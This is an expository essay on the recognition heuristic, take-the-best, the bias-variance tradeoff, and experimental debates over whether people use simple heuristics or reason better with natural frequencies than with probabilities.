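Take N cities, of which a person recognises n. Call the recognition validity α. Call the knowledge validity β, which is the share of right answers the person gives when she recognises both cities and has to use other facts. Any pair is one of three kinds. If she recognises one city, she is right with probability α. If she recognises neither, she guesses and is right half the time. If she recognises both, she is right with probability β. Weighting each by how often it comes up gives her overall accuracy:

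accuracy = 2 · (n/N) · ((N − n)/(N − 1)) · α + ((N − n)/N) · ((N − n − 1)/(N − 1)) · ½ + (n/N) · ((n − 1)/(N − 1)) · β

Suppose there are 100 cities, which form 4,950 pairs, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6. Someone who recognises 50 cities recognises exactly one city in 2,500 of the pairs and gets 2,000 of those right. She recognises neither city in 1,225 pairs, so she guesses and gets about 612 right. She recognises both in the remaining 1,225, where she uses her other knowledge and gets 735 right. Her overall score is about 67.6 percent. Someone who recognises all 100 cities can never use recognition and scores 60 percent. Someone who recognises 60 cities gets the highest score, about 68.1 percent.

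The effect appears whenever α is greater than β. Learning the hundredth name moves 99 pairs from the kind she gets 80 percent right to the kind she gets 60 percent right, so she answers about 20 fewer correctly. If her other knowledge were good enough to make β larger than α, learning the last names would help.

The formula assumes that α and β stay the same however many names a person knows. The 1996 simulation made the same assumption for recognition, and it may not hold for real people. Calling this a benefit of ignorance is also slightly misleading. When a person knew only half the names, not recognizing a name was a good clue to size, and she lost that clue by learning the rest. If she remembered which names she had learned recently, she could keep using the clue and her score would not fall.

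### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton's main explanation is statistical and doesn't depend on recognition. When a method learns from a sample and then predicts new cases, its expected error has three parts:

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

"Bias" has its statistical meaning here. Suppose someone draws many samples of the same size from the same environment and fits the method to each one. The method's bias is the difference between the average of the fitted predictions and the truth. Its variance is how widely the predictions scatter around their average. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict.

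Suppose one rule ignores the data and is always wrong by 2 units. Its bias is 2 and its variance is 0, so its mean squared error, apart from noise, is always 4. Another method has no bias, but its variance is 40 divided by the number of cases it has learned from. After 5 cases its error is 8, twice that of the rule that ignores the data. The two are equal after 10 cases, and after 40 the unbiased method's error is only 1.

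Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this by fitting polynomial curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. Polynomials of higher degree can have more bends, so they fitted each sample more closely. But a polynomial of degree 4 best predicted the temperatures on the other days. Curves with more bends did worse because they also fitted chance variation in the 30 sampled days, which statisticians call overfitting. Gigerenzer and Brighton then invented a place where the true temperature pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. A polynomial of degree 2 is biased here because it can never match that pattern exactly. It still predicted better than one of degree 10, which can match the pattern but varied too much from one sample to the next.

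In their account, take-the-best succeeds because it has low variance. Lower bias can't explain its success, because a flexible method such as a neural network can reproduce any set of choices that take-the-best would make. Take-the-best ignores how the cues depend on one another. In the German data, the correlations between cues range from −0.25 to 0.54, but a method that tries to estimate these dependencies from few observations will often get them wrong.

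In 1999 Gigerenzer, Goldstein and Jean Czerlinski had compared methods on 20 sets of real data, ten of them from a regression textbook, which partly answers the LessWrong commenter's suspicion that the problem was hand-picked. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted every method to one half of the data and tested it on the other half, a procedure called cross-validation. Regression fitted the first half best, but on average it predicted the second half worse than both tallying and take-the-best. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, and the others used 7.7. Before seeing such results, experienced decision theorists had consistently guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

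### Machine-learning rivals

Regression is a fairly weak benchmark. In 2003 Nick Chater, Mike Oaksford and two colleagues tested take-the-best on the German cities against a neural network, two methods that judge a new case by its similarity to remembered ones, and C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat all of them when they learned from up to 40 percent of the cities, but the more complex methods did better with larger samples. One would expect this from bias and variance, and it seems to set a clear limit on the usefulness of take-the-best.

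Henry Brighton disputed that limit in 2006. Chater and his colleagues had tested the methods on all the cities, including those the methods had learned from, which favored methods that had overfitted. When Brighton tested only on new cities, take-the-best beat every rival at every sample size. He found much the same pattern across the 20 data sets. His criticism is sound, because a method can score well on familiar cases and still predict new ones badly. But Brighton was defending his own side, and with only 83 cities, even the largest sample is small by the standards of machine learning, so we can't tell from his result what would happen with thousands of cases.

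Simple rules do better in these studies because data are scarce. A person who thought a thousand times faster but had seen the same few cases would gain nothing by switching from take-the-best to regression, while a person who had seen many more cases might. The usual explanation, that people use heuristics because their brains are too slow for anything better, doesn't account for this.

### Which environments favour simple rules

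The best-known condition that favours take-the-best is that the cue weights are noncompensatory, meaning that each weight is larger than the sum of all those after it. Suppose that the right way to judge is to add up weighted cues, and that the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first cue then determines the result even if all the later cues point the other way. With such weights, take-the-best makes exactly the same choices as the full calculation, provided that it searches the cues in order of weight. With weights of 5, 4 and 3, the last two cues together can outweigh the first, so the two methods will sometimes give different answers.

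A related theorem uses each cue's odds, which are v/(1 − v) for a cue with validity v, so a validity of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. No method can beat take-the-best if the cues are independent of one another given the right answer and each cue's odds are greater than the product of the odds of all the cues after it. Validities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 meet the second condition, because 9 is greater than 2.33 × 1.5 and 2.33 is greater than 1.5. The German cities don't meet it, because the exposition cue has odds of about 10 to 1, while the odds of two later cues, the football team and the railway line, multiply to about 24 to 1. So this theorem can't explain how well take-the-best did there.

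The computer scientist Özgür Şimşek examined two further conditions in 2013, dominance and cumulative dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Any sensible rule will then choose it, and looking at more cues doesn't help. Cumulative dominance is a weaker condition. It compares running totals of each option's positive cues, counted in order of importance. One option cumulatively dominates another if its total is never behind and is ahead at some point. For example, if option A has the first and third features and option B has only the second, the totals are 1, 1, 2 for A and 0, 1, 1 for B. A then has the higher weighted sum under any positive weights that never increase down the list. Take-the-best also chooses A, because the first cue that distinguishes two such options must favour the cumulatively dominant one.

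Redundancy among cues also helps, because someone who stops at the first cue misses little when the others largely repeat it. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2012), in *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?*, summarise the evidence by recommending take-the-best when cues overlap and differ considerably in validity, and tallying when cues overlap little and have similar validities. The advice on tallying is not entirely settled, since work in the 1970s found that tallying did well against regression when cues were correlated.

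Under most of these conditions, take-the-best agrees with a fuller calculation, but that doesn't mean it predicts best from a sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton showed this by comparing it with a more laborious version that reconsiders the validity of the remaining cues after placing each one in the order. The laborious version predicted better in an artificial environment with noncompensatory, uncorrelated cues, where take-the-best has no bias. Take-the-best predicted better in another environment, where all the cues correlated as strongly as possible with the right answer. Variance accounted for nearly all the difference both times.

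This makes the theory harder to use as advice, because a person with a new problem rarely knows the true weights of the cues or how much they overlap. If she did, she would need a heuristic less.

### Are heuristics just strong assumptions?

The most serious challenge to less-is-more comes from a mathematical result that joins heuristics and regression into one family. Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, start from the fact that a Bayesian combines data with a prior, which is what she assumed before seeing the data. Ordinary regression in effect has no prior, so it relies entirely on the sample. A common remedy, called ridge regression, penalises large weights by choosing the weights w that minimise

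‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

Here y is the list of outcomes, X is the table of cues, and θ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is mathematically equivalent to a prior belief that the weights are close to zero, and a larger θ means a stronger belief.

Parpart and colleagues also assumed that people already know which way each cue points, for instance that a higher league position never makes a football team less likely to win. They then strengthened the prior without limit. This shrinks all the weights towards zero, but it also makes them equal relative to one another. Because a choice between two options depends only on the relative weights, in the limit the Bayesian counts the cues in favour of each option, which is tallying.

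Take-the-best can be derived from a different prior, one that penalises only the model's adjustment for overlap between cues. As this penalty grows, each cue's weight approaches 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity, so a validity of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.8. Choosing by the single cue with the largest effect is then the same as using take-the-best. With no penalty, the model is ordinary regression.

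The prior can take any strength between these extremes, so they could test which strength predicts best. They used the same 20 data sets as Czerlinski and her colleagues, with 10, 20 or 115 comparisons to learn from, and repeated each test 1,000 times. With 10 or 20 comparisons, they reproduced the original finding: tallying beat ordinary regression in 11 of the 20 data sets, and take-the-best beat it in 18. But in all 20 data sets, an intermediate prior, which gives doubtful information less weight without discarding it, did better than either extreme.

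They also found that regression predicted better than tallying when both methods were given the direction of every cue. With small samples, ordinary regression sometimes gets a cue's direction wrong, and a good part of tallying's advantage seems to come from avoiding that mistake. Sample size also mattered for take-the-best. In a set of 22 houses, it picked the more expensive of two more accurately than regression after 20 comparisons, but less accurately after 100.

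Parpart and colleagues conclude that discarding information is rarely, if ever, best. This contradicts Gigerenzer and Brighton's statement that in less-is-more situations minds would gain nothing from complex strategies, even if these took no extra effort. It does not contradict the more modest claim that simple rules often beat the standard methods that psychologists and economists had treated as ideal. Gigerenzer and Sturm had made a similarly modest claim in an example about investing, where they said they were comparing a heuristic with its alternatives, not identifying the best possible method.

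The result also gives some support to Muehlhauser's reply to Gigerenzer on LessWrong, that Bayes's rule defines the right answer and heuristics are practical ways to approximate it, but only if the prior is good. Parpart and colleagues tried about twenty strengths of prior and scored each on the test comparisons, so they could identify the best strength only after seeing the answers. Someone with a new problem would have to choose the strength in advance or estimate it from part of a small sample. However, the best strength was roughly the same for different sample sizes, which suggests that a person could learn it from experience with similar problems.

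*Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) proposes a computational model of how people discover different heuristics. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the brain uses such simple rules at all. It may use all the evidence and give the less reliable parts little weight, and a person who did that would often make the same choices as someone using take-the-best.

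## Do people actually use these heuristics?

Simulations show how accurate take-the-best would be if people used it, but not whether they do. This matters for the dispute about human rationality, because the accuracy of simple rules doesn't defend human judgement if people rarely follow them.

Gigerenzer and Brighton count the move from vague labels to computational models among the main advances in the study of heuristics. Precise models are also easier to disprove, and psychologists have been trying to disprove these for two decades. They have concentrated on the recognition heuristic because it boldly predicts that when a person recognises only one of two cities, nothing else she knows about that city will change her answer.

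### The first experiments

Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked 22 students at the University of Chicago to pick the larger city in every pair drawn from the 25 or 30 largest German cities. The students also ticked the names they had heard of. When students recognised only one city in a pair, they chose it 90 percent of the time on average. The least consistent student did so 73 percent of the time, and the most consistent on all 156 occasions.

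Another experiment tested whether people rely on recognition even when they have other knowledge that conflicts with it. Twenty-one students learned that nine of the 30 largest German cities have a football team in the top division, and that a city with a team is larger than one without in 78 percent of pairs. They also learned the names of four well-known cities with teams and four without, and could consult their notes during the test. The important questions paired a well-known city that had no team with a city the student had never heard of. Goldstein and Gigerenzer argued that the football information favoured choosing the unknown city as the larger, since it might have a team. The students chose the familiar city in 273 of 296 cases, and 12 of the 21 did so every time.

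Goldstein and Gigerenzer took this as support for the claim that people ignore everything except recognition. However, the football information was very weak. Five of the nine teams belonged to the 22 cities that the students had not learned about, so an unknown city had a 5 in 22 chance of having one. With a team, it would be larger 78 percent of the time, and without one the students could only guess. The chance that the unknown city was larger, judging by football alone, was therefore

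(5/22) × 0.78 + (17/22) × 0.5 ≈ 0.56

When other Chicago students recognized only one of two German cities, it had been the larger one about 80 percent of the time. Someone who carefully weighed both recognition and football would also have chosen the familiar city, so the experiment could not separate the students who ignored football from those who considered it and found it too weak. Pohl (2011) notes more generally, in *On the use of recognition in inferential decision making*, that few other cues are strong enough to overturn recognition where it is a very good guide.

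### Small towns and famous disasters

A better test uses places that people recognise but have good reason to think are small. Oppenheimer (2003), in *Not so fast! (and not so frugal!)*, took six local cities, including Cupertino and Sausalito, from the apartment listings in a newspaper near Stanford. He paired each with an invented city, such as Heingjing or Las Besas, and asked 50 people at the university which was larger. People recognised the local city but not the invented one in 81 answers, and they chose the local city in only 37 percent of those.

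This result contradicts what Goldstein and Gigerenzer wrote the year before. They acknowledged that people may recognise something because it is small, but said the heuristic still predicts they will choose it.

Oppenheimer saw that knowing a city is small might be a special case, so he ran a second experiment with 172 undergraduates and places that are famous for reasons other than size, such as Chernobyl, Nantucket and Timbuktu. The students chose the famous place in slightly over 40 percent of 410 usable answers, again significantly less often than chance. He described these places as of unknown size, but many people who have heard of Nantucket probably know that it is small. Some of the invented names might also have suggested a city in a populous country, but when Oppenheimer checked pairs that seemed to come from the same country, such as Chernobyl and the invented Svatlanov, he found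 the same pattern.

Kahneman later cited these experiments when he called the evidence for such heuristics "thin and contested", in a note that Collins quotes in *Kahneman's optimistic view of the mind*. He thought it quite reasonable for someone who knows that a city is small to guess that the unknown one is larger. Here he was defending the people in the experiment and objecting to Gigerenzer's description of how people think.

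Other psychologists found subtler effects of knowledge. Two 2006 papers, one by Newell and Fernandez and one by Richter and Späth, reported that what people know about a recognised option affects how often they choose it. Pohl reports that when experiments taught people facts that counted against the option they recognised, they chose it somewhat less often on average. But many went on choosing it whatever they had learned, and the average fell mainly because some of the others changed their strategy.

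### Separating recognition from knowledge

The 90 percent figure from Chicago is an adherence rate, which is how often people make the choice the heuristic predicts. It overstates how often they use the heuristic, because the cities people have heard of are also the ones they know most about. A student who picks Berlin over an unknown city may be relying on recognition, but she may also know that Berlin is the capital or that it is huge.

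Guessing also raises the rate. Pohl gives the example of a person who chooses the recognised city 70 percent of the time. If the other 30 percent are guesses, about as many guesses should have picked the recognised city by chance, which leaves only 40 percent that might come from the heuristic.

*One-Reason Decision Making Unveiled* (Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl, 2010) presents a statistical model for estimating how often people rely on recognition alone. It uses the fact that someone who ignores everything else can't tell when recognition points to the wrong answer, so she will choose the recognised city just as often when it is the smaller one as when it is the larger one. Someone who uses other knowledge will choose it more often when it is larger.

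Call the probability of using recognition alone r, and the probability that a person's other knowledge gives the right answer b. When she recognises only one city, the model implies:

probability of choosing it when it is larger = r + (1 − r)b

probability of choosing it when it is smaller = r + (1 − r)(1 − b)

The difference between the two is (1 − r)(2b − 1). Researchers can estimate b from the pairs in which she recognises both cities, then solve for r.

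Suppose b is 0.65, and a group chooses the recognised city 86 percent of the time when it is larger and 74 percent of the time when it is smaller. Dividing the difference, 0.12, by 2b − 1, which is 0.30, gives 0.4 for 1 − r, so r is 0.6. If the recognised city is larger in three-quarters of the pairs, the group's adherence rate is 83 percent, although its members use recognition alone only 60 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that people's knowledge is equally reliable whether they recognise one city or both, which may not be quite true.

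Hilbig and colleagues applied the model to eight data sets and found that recognition alone could not account for people's choices, even if people followed it only with some probability. *Precise models deserve precise measures* (Hilbig, 2010) reports that the model fit these data well and that r rose when experimenters told participants to use the recognition heuristic, as it should if r is a valid measure.

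He also compared several measures on simulated people, so he knew how many used the heuristic. He created eleven groups of 1,000, and the share using the heuristic ranged from 1 to 99 percent across groups. Adherence rates overestimated its use by about 30 percentage points on average and by as much as 61. Estimates of r were off by about 2 points under ideal conditions, and by about 8 when recognition and other knowledge tended to agree. In that last condition, which is the most like real life, the model tended to overestimate use of the heuristic when few people used it. Hilbig was testing a method he had helped to invent, but the errors in adherence rates are too large for that to matter much.

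In one set of real data, people chose the recognised city 71 percent of the time, but the model estimated that they relied on recognition alone 40 percent of the time. That estimate is much lower than the figures in the early reports. It is also a group average, so it could mean that 40 percent of people always use the heuristic or that everyone uses it 40 percent of the time.

### Does knowing less help real people?

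If people don't rely strictly on recognition, the less-is-more effect should be weaker than the formula predicts. Goldstein and Gigerenzer looked for the effect in two experiments.

In the first study, 52 Chicago students answered 100 questions about the largest American cities and 100 about the largest German ones. They got 71.1 percent right for American cities and 71.4 percent for German ones, although they recognised only about half of the German cities. Doing as well on the foreign cities is remarkable, but a difference of 0.3 points does not show that ignorance helped, and Pohl points out that Goldstein and Gigerenzer reported no statistical test of the difference. The two had expected the effect to be hard to find, because many of the students could put the largest American cities in order, and anyone who knows the top five in order and guesses the rest will score 71 percent on average.

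In the second, 16 residents of Munich came to the laboratory once a week for four weeks and answered questions about American cities. Seeing the same names repeatedly made unfamiliar cities seem familiar. On questions repeated from the first week, accuracy fell from 74.8 to 71.3 percent. The drop was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), and the more usual two-sided test would give about 0.09. The participants seemed to use the new familiarity, since they chose a city they had seen in the experiment over a completely new one 74 percent of the time.

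Later evidence is no stronger. Pohl calculated how large the effect could be in eight data sets and found that four should not show it at all, because recognition was no better a guide than other knowledge. In the other four, the largest possible effects were between 2.2 and 8 percentage points. When he tested people on Belgian, Italian and German cities, they did best on the cities they recognised most often. Some reports of the effect compare two people, one of whom recognised fewer names but scored higher. Pohl notes that a few such pairs will turn up by chance in almost any group, and that the same data also contain pairs that show the opposite.

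The formula is still correct, but the effect is large only when people follow recognition closely enough on subjects where it is a good enough guide, and they seldom seem to do that.

### The defenders' replies

Thorsten Pachur, Arndt Bröder and Julian Marewski argued in 2008 that many of the critical experiments had not tested the recognition heuristic fairly. They listed eight problems, including that some experimenters had used invented names, displayed the facts on a screen so that nobody had to remember them, or picked topics in which recognition was a poor guide. Others had asked about places whose size people already knew, as Oppenheimer did. In 2011 Gigerenzer and Goldstein reduced the requirements for a fair test to three: recognition must be a good guide to the answer, people must draw on memory, and they must have come to recognise the names in ordinary life.

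These are sensible limits for a theory about memory. A person who knows that Sausalito is small doesn't need to infer its size. But Goldstein and Gigerenzer's own experiments also break these limits. They let students keep notes on the football teams, and they created recognition artificially in Munich. Pohl points out that excluding places people know to be small contradicts Goldstein and Gigerenzer's 2002 statement.

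The requirements also make the theory harder to test. If people may use only what they learned in ordinary life, the experimenter doesn't know what they know, and can't tell whether they chose a city because they recognised it or because they knew it had an airport. Hilbig favours natural recognition in experiments, but he considers this a serious obstacle, and his model is an attempt to get around it.

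The defenders also changed the theory. In 2011 Gigerenzer and Goldstein adopted a step that Pachur and Ralph Hertwig had suggested in 2006, in which people who recognise one of the options then check whether recognition is worth trusting in this case. They may set the heuristic aside if they have a better cue, know the answer, or know that a place is famous for something unrelated to its size, as with Chernobyl. This checking step fits Oppenheimer's results well, but Pohl objects that someone who searches her memory for reasons not to trust recognition is no longer taking a shortcut. The revised theory implies that people use recognition when they can't think of anything better, which few of the critics would deny.

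The check may be very quick. Marewski and his colleagues proposed that people notice how fast a name comes to mind and trust recognition more when it comes quickly. Edgar Erdfelder and two colleagues proposed that, instead of simply recognising a name or not, people can be in three states of memory: certain they know it, certain they don't, or unsure. People should then rely on recognition most when they are certain about both names. Reanalyses of 16 sets of city data later supported this idea. People relied on recognition more when they also knew something else about the recognised city, which counts against the original theory, in which such knowledge makes no difference.

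The argument became heated enough for the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* to publish a three-part special issue as an adversarial collaboration, a joint project by researchers who disagree. In the closing overview, *Recognition-based judgments and decisions*, Marewski, Pohl and Vitouch consider whether some of the misunderstanding came from how the theory developed and how its authors described it.

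### Take-the-best and its rivals

Tests of take-the-best face the same problem, since weighing all the cues often leads to the same choice. Bröder's experiments in 2000 ruled out the idea that everyone uses it, but some participants seemed to, and more did when they had to pay for information. In 2003 he and Stefanie Schiffer introduced a method that many researchers have since adopted. They chose facts about the options so that different strategies would lead to different patterns of answers, then calculated which strategy was most likely to have produced each person's answers.

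Experiments have given some support to the idea that people use simple rules more when they have to retrieve the cues from memory than when they can see them all. Response times also suggest that some people use simple rules. In 2007, Bröder and Wolfgang Gaissmaier found that participants whose choices best fit take-the-best took longer when they had to go further down the list of cues to find one that distinguished the options. This is what one would expect if they were checking cues one at a time, and it is better evidence than choices alone. The evidence is less favourable for the recognition heuristic. Hilbig and Pohl measured response times in three experiments in 2009, and most of the results fit the view that people are slower when the evidence for the two options is nearly balanced.

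Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch proposed a different explanation in 2008. In their model, the mind considers all the available cues at once, and the cues and options strengthen or weaken one another until they form a consistent interpretation. This happens automatically, so combining many cues need not take much time or effort. A strong cue can dominate the result and make it look as if the person considered nothing else.

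Glöckner and Bröder compared Glöckner and Betsch's model with the recognition heuristic by showing people American cities, some familiar and some not, along with three further facts about each. Based on choices alone, up to 36 percent of participants seemed to use recognition or another rule that lets one cue decide. When the researchers also considered response times and confidence, the model best described 77.5 percent of participants, and the recognition heuristic at most 7.5 percent. The two analyses didn't sort people into exactly the same categories, but they suggest that choices alone can make simple rules look more common than they are. The heuristic's defenders can fairly reply that they wouldn't expect people to rely on recognition when other facts are on the screen, as they were here.

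### How would anyone know which heuristic to use?

Gigerenzer's group calls the mind's stock of heuristics an "adaptive toolbox". The mind then needs a way to select the right heuristic for each problem. Goldstein and Gigerenzer suggested that people's knowledge of which heuristic to use could be innate, passed on by other people, or learned by experience.

They give an example of the first in Norway rats, which prefer a food they have smelled on another rat's breath to one they don't recognise, even if the other rat was ill. But nobody is born knowing that large cities are more famous. Goldstein and Gigerenzer showed that there is a pattern for people to learn. They counted articles in the *Chicago Tribune* that mentioned each of 83 German cities and asked 67 Chicago residents which cities they had heard of. A city's population correlated 0.70 with the number of articles, and the number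 of articles correlated 0.79 with how many people recognised the city. They found similar figures for American cities in a German newspaper. But these figures don't explain how a person learns that recognition is informative, or how she knows when to stop relying on it.

In an experiment by Pohl, people had to say which of two Swiss cities was further from Interlaken, which is near the middle of the country. Recognising a city's name doesn't help answer this question. Some participants nearly always chose the city they recognised, others nearly always chose the one they didn't, and both groups did about as well as guessing. Evidently people can settle on a recognition rule where it has no value, so they can fail to match the rule to the environment.

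Oppenheimer raised a more basic difficulty. His participants compared the populations of cities, as Goldstein and Gigerenzer's did, and only the cities were different. If they chose a different heuristic because of what they knew about those cities, they had to consult that knowledge before deciding to ignore it. In a typical experiment with 20 cities and 190 pairs, the type of question changes unpredictably, so participants would have to select a heuristic again for each pair. Pohl thinks this is too cumbersome to be how people decide.

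One way to avoid the problem is to replace the toolbox with a single adjustable process. Ben Newell and Michael Lee tested a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to choose. A person who needs little evidence stops at the first useful cue, as if using take-the-best, while a more cautious person keeps looking. Their model described people's choices better than take-the-best alone did. It doesn't explain what determines how much evidence a person needs, although adjusting one setting seems easier than choosing between separate procedures.

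*On the role of recognition in consumer choice* describes a consensus, now shared by researchers on both sides, that the recognition heuristic explains how some people behave in some circumstances, especially when they are trying to save mental effort. Hilbig concludes much the same about take-the-best, which does not describe people in general but seems impossible to refute altogether. Individual differences remain hard to explain. If people use recognition because it suits the environment, those with similar knowledge who are asked about the same cities should rely on it to a similar extent, but some follow it almost every time and others only occasionally.

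## Does the mind reason better with frequencies than with probabilities?

When participants have every number they need and still get the answer wrong, Gigerenzer often blames the format. He argues that people do much better when they receive the same facts as counts of cases, as they would in ordinary experience. If he is right, the errors are weaker evidence of the mind's limits than Tversky and Kahneman supposed.

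### The mammography problem

The physician David Eddy made a problem of this kind well known in 1982. Suppose that 1 percent of forty-year-old women who go for routine screening have breast cancer. Mammograms are positive for 80 percent of the women with cancer and 9.6 percent of the women without it. If a woman's mammogram is positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

Doctors often answer 70 or 80 percent. Bayes's rule gives a much lower figure:

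P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 0.078

To reach the answer, a doctor has to calculate the share of women without cancer, work out which two pairs of numbers to multiply, add the results and divide.

In the frequency version, 10 of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the other 990, about 95 test positive. So 103 women test positive and 8 of them have cancer, which is again 7.8 percent. This version needs one addition and one division.

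These counts are natural frequencies, meaning counts of cases as someone would meet them in experience, with the base rates kept in. A doctor who saw 1,000 women one after another and kept a record would get numbers like these. The multiplications are unnecessary because the 8 and the 95 already reflect how rare the disease is.

Other counts don't have this advantage. Suppose 800 out of every 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and so do 96 out of every 1,000 women without it. Dividing 800 by 896 gives 89 percent, which would be correct only if the two groups were equally large. Such counts are called normalised frequencies, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report in *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning* that people do no better with them than with probabilities. Many readers had missed the distinction between normalised and natural frequencies, and it was still causing confusion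 in 2011. That year, one medical review found that people understood natural frequencies better than probabilities, while an article in another journal found that natural frequencies were not the best format for describing a treatment's benefits and harms. Gigerenzer (2011) replied in *What are natural frequencies?* that the contradiction came from different definitions, not conflicting data.

### Students, doctors and a disease with no name

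The first large test was Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*. Sixty students at the University of Salzburg worked through 15 problems, including the mammography problem, in more than one format. They reasoned correctly 16 percent of the time when the problems used probabilities and 46 percent of the time when they used natural frequencies. The researchers checked the students' written working as well as their answers, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain much of the difference.

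Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, repeated the comparison with 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf who had practised for an average of 14 years. The physicians judged what a positive result meant for four common diagnostic tests. They got 10 percent of the answers right with probabilities and 46 percent with natural frequencies. On the mammography question, 8 percent were right with probabilities. Only about two dozen doctors saw each version of a question, so the exact percentages are rough, but the gap is very large for people whose job includes this kind of judgement.

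Such mistakes also happen in real consultations. Gigerenzer and two colleagues studied 20 AIDS counsellors who were advising a client at low risk, and all of them explained the risks in probabilities and percentages. One said that about 0.1 percent of men like the client had HIV and that the test was 99.9 percent accurate for both infected and uninfected people. When asked what a positive result would mean, he said the client would have a 99.9 percent chance of being infected. He could have seen the error by using counts. Out of 1,000 such men, one is infected and will almost certainly test positive, and about one of the other 999 will test positive too, so a man who tests positive has about a 1 in 2 chance of being infected.

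*Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1996) reports the highest success rates. Cosmides and Tooby used a problem that had earlier been given to staff and students at Harvard Medical School. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test for it has a false positive rate of 5 percent. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? The answer is about 2 percent, if the test never misses a case. Only 18 percent of the Harvard group gave that answer, and 45 percent said 95 percent. When Cosmides and Tooby gave the same wording to 25 Stanford students, 12 percent were right and 56 percent said 95 percent.

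Part of the trouble was the phrase "false positive rate". It means the share of healthy people who test positive, but it is easy to read as the share of positive results that are wrong. Read that way, a rate of 5 percent makes 95 percent the right answer. Cosmides and Tooby considered another explanation, that students ignored the base rate and treated illness and health as equally likely beforehand, which also leads to an answer of about 95 percent. They tested a version of the problem with a rate of 40 percent, where misreading the phrase leads to 60 percent and assuming equal odds leads to about 71 percent. They concluded that many students had misread the phrase, so some of what looked like neglect of base rates was unfamiliarity with a technical term.

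Explaining the term and stating that the test detects every case raised the success rate from 12 to 36 percent. Cosmides and Tooby then separately varied how they presented the information and how they phrased the question. The table gives the share of correct answers for nine clarified versions, each given to 25 students.

| | Question about one person's chance | Question about how many people |
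|---|---|---|
| Information in percentages | 38% | 59% |
| Information in counts | 56% | 73% |

Each change helped by itself, and the two together helped most. In the two groups given only counts, with a sample of 1,000 people spelled out, 76 percent answered correctly. When students also had to draw the population and mark the people in it, 23 out of 25 answered correctly.

One of the counts was normalised, because the students read that 50 out of every 1,000 healthy people test positive. But a sample of 1,000 with one ill person has 999 healthy ones, so the difference hardly matters, and a student could add 1 and 50 and answer "1 out of 51". With a common disease, the sample would include far fewer healthy people, and a student who used the 50 in the same way would count too many false positives.

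### Did people evolve to count?

Cosmides and Tooby wanted to explain these results as well as produce them. Their frequentist hypothesis is that evolution equipped people with mechanisms of inference that take counts as input and give counts as output. (Frequentists are the statisticians who apply probability only to repeated events.)

Cosmides and Tooby start from what our ancestors could have observed. A hunter could notice that 5 of the last 20 hunts in the north canyon had succeeded, but he couldn't see that today's hunt had a 0.25 chance of success, because a single hunt either succeeds or fails. If he remembers "5 out of 20" instead of 0.25, he also keeps the sample size, so he knows how far to trust the figure. After another failure, he can change it to 5 out of 21. If winter comes, he can go back and count only the winter hunts.

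They also attacked the usual explanation for why people use heuristics, that the mind is too limited for probability theory. A pocket calculator can carry out Bayes's rule with a line or two of code, and human vision requires far more complicated processing. Biologists had also found sophisticated statistical behaviour in foraging birds and insects. If a bee's brain can handle such statistics, general "mental limitations" don't explain why a human brain could not.

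This is a good reply to one argument against the hypothesis, but it isn't evidence that humans have such a mechanism, and the experiments don't provide much evidence either. The problems use numerals, as in "50 out of every 1000", and Cosmides and Tooby accept that no mechanism could have evolved to read those. They suggest that school arithmetic and a vocabulary of numbers connect to an older system that does the rest. But the counts also make the problem easier for anyone who can add and divide, even without such a system. Judging by their rough calculations, the successful students mostly counted the people in each category, which Stanford students can presumably do without a special mechanism for statistics.

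Their hypothesis is also more modest than their article's title suggests. They claim that at least one mental mechanism works on counts, not that all do, and they take no position on whether single events have probabilities.

### Seeing one group inside another

The main alternative is the nested-sets explanation. On this view, people go wrong because they don't see how the groups fit together, and natural frequencies help by showing that the 8 women with cancer are part of the 103 who tested positive. Any format that makes this relation visible should help, whether or not it uses counts. Barbey and Sloman defended this explanation in *Base-rate respect* (2007), arguing that people who see the relation can apply a general ability to reason about sets, without needing a mechanism that evolved to handle frequencies.

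Some of their best evidence comes from Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez, who in 2001 described single cases in terms of "chances". In the mammography problem, a woman would have 10 chances in 1,000 of having cancer, and she would test positive in 8 of those 10. A strict frequentist mechanism should not be able to use this information, because it is about one woman, yet people did about as well as they do with counts. Diagrams that show one group inside another can also help.

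Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that the nested-sets idea merely restated what they had said in 1995, and that the "chances" used the same whole numbers as natural frequencies. They have a point, because they had always explained the effect by simpler calculation as well as evolution. Readers may well translate "8 of those 10 chances" into 8 of 10 women. But if a statement about one person counts as a natural frequency whenever its numbers nest properly, nested-sets theorists have little left to dispute, and the evolutionary claim loses its most distinctive prediction.

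The nested-sets explanation has its own difficulty with one of the 1995 results. The students also saw a short version of each problem, with just the two quantities they needed. In the cancer problem, the probabilities would be a 0.8 percent chance that a woman both has cancer and tests positive, and a 10.3 percent chance that she tests positive. Dividing the first by the second gives the answer, but students reasoned correctly in only 28 percent of these cases, compared with 50 percent when they had the same information as counts. They did better with counts on all 15 problems, so easier arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. A defender of nested sets could say that the two percentages don't make the subset visible. That may be true, but then we need a way to tell which formats make it visible before seeing how well people do.

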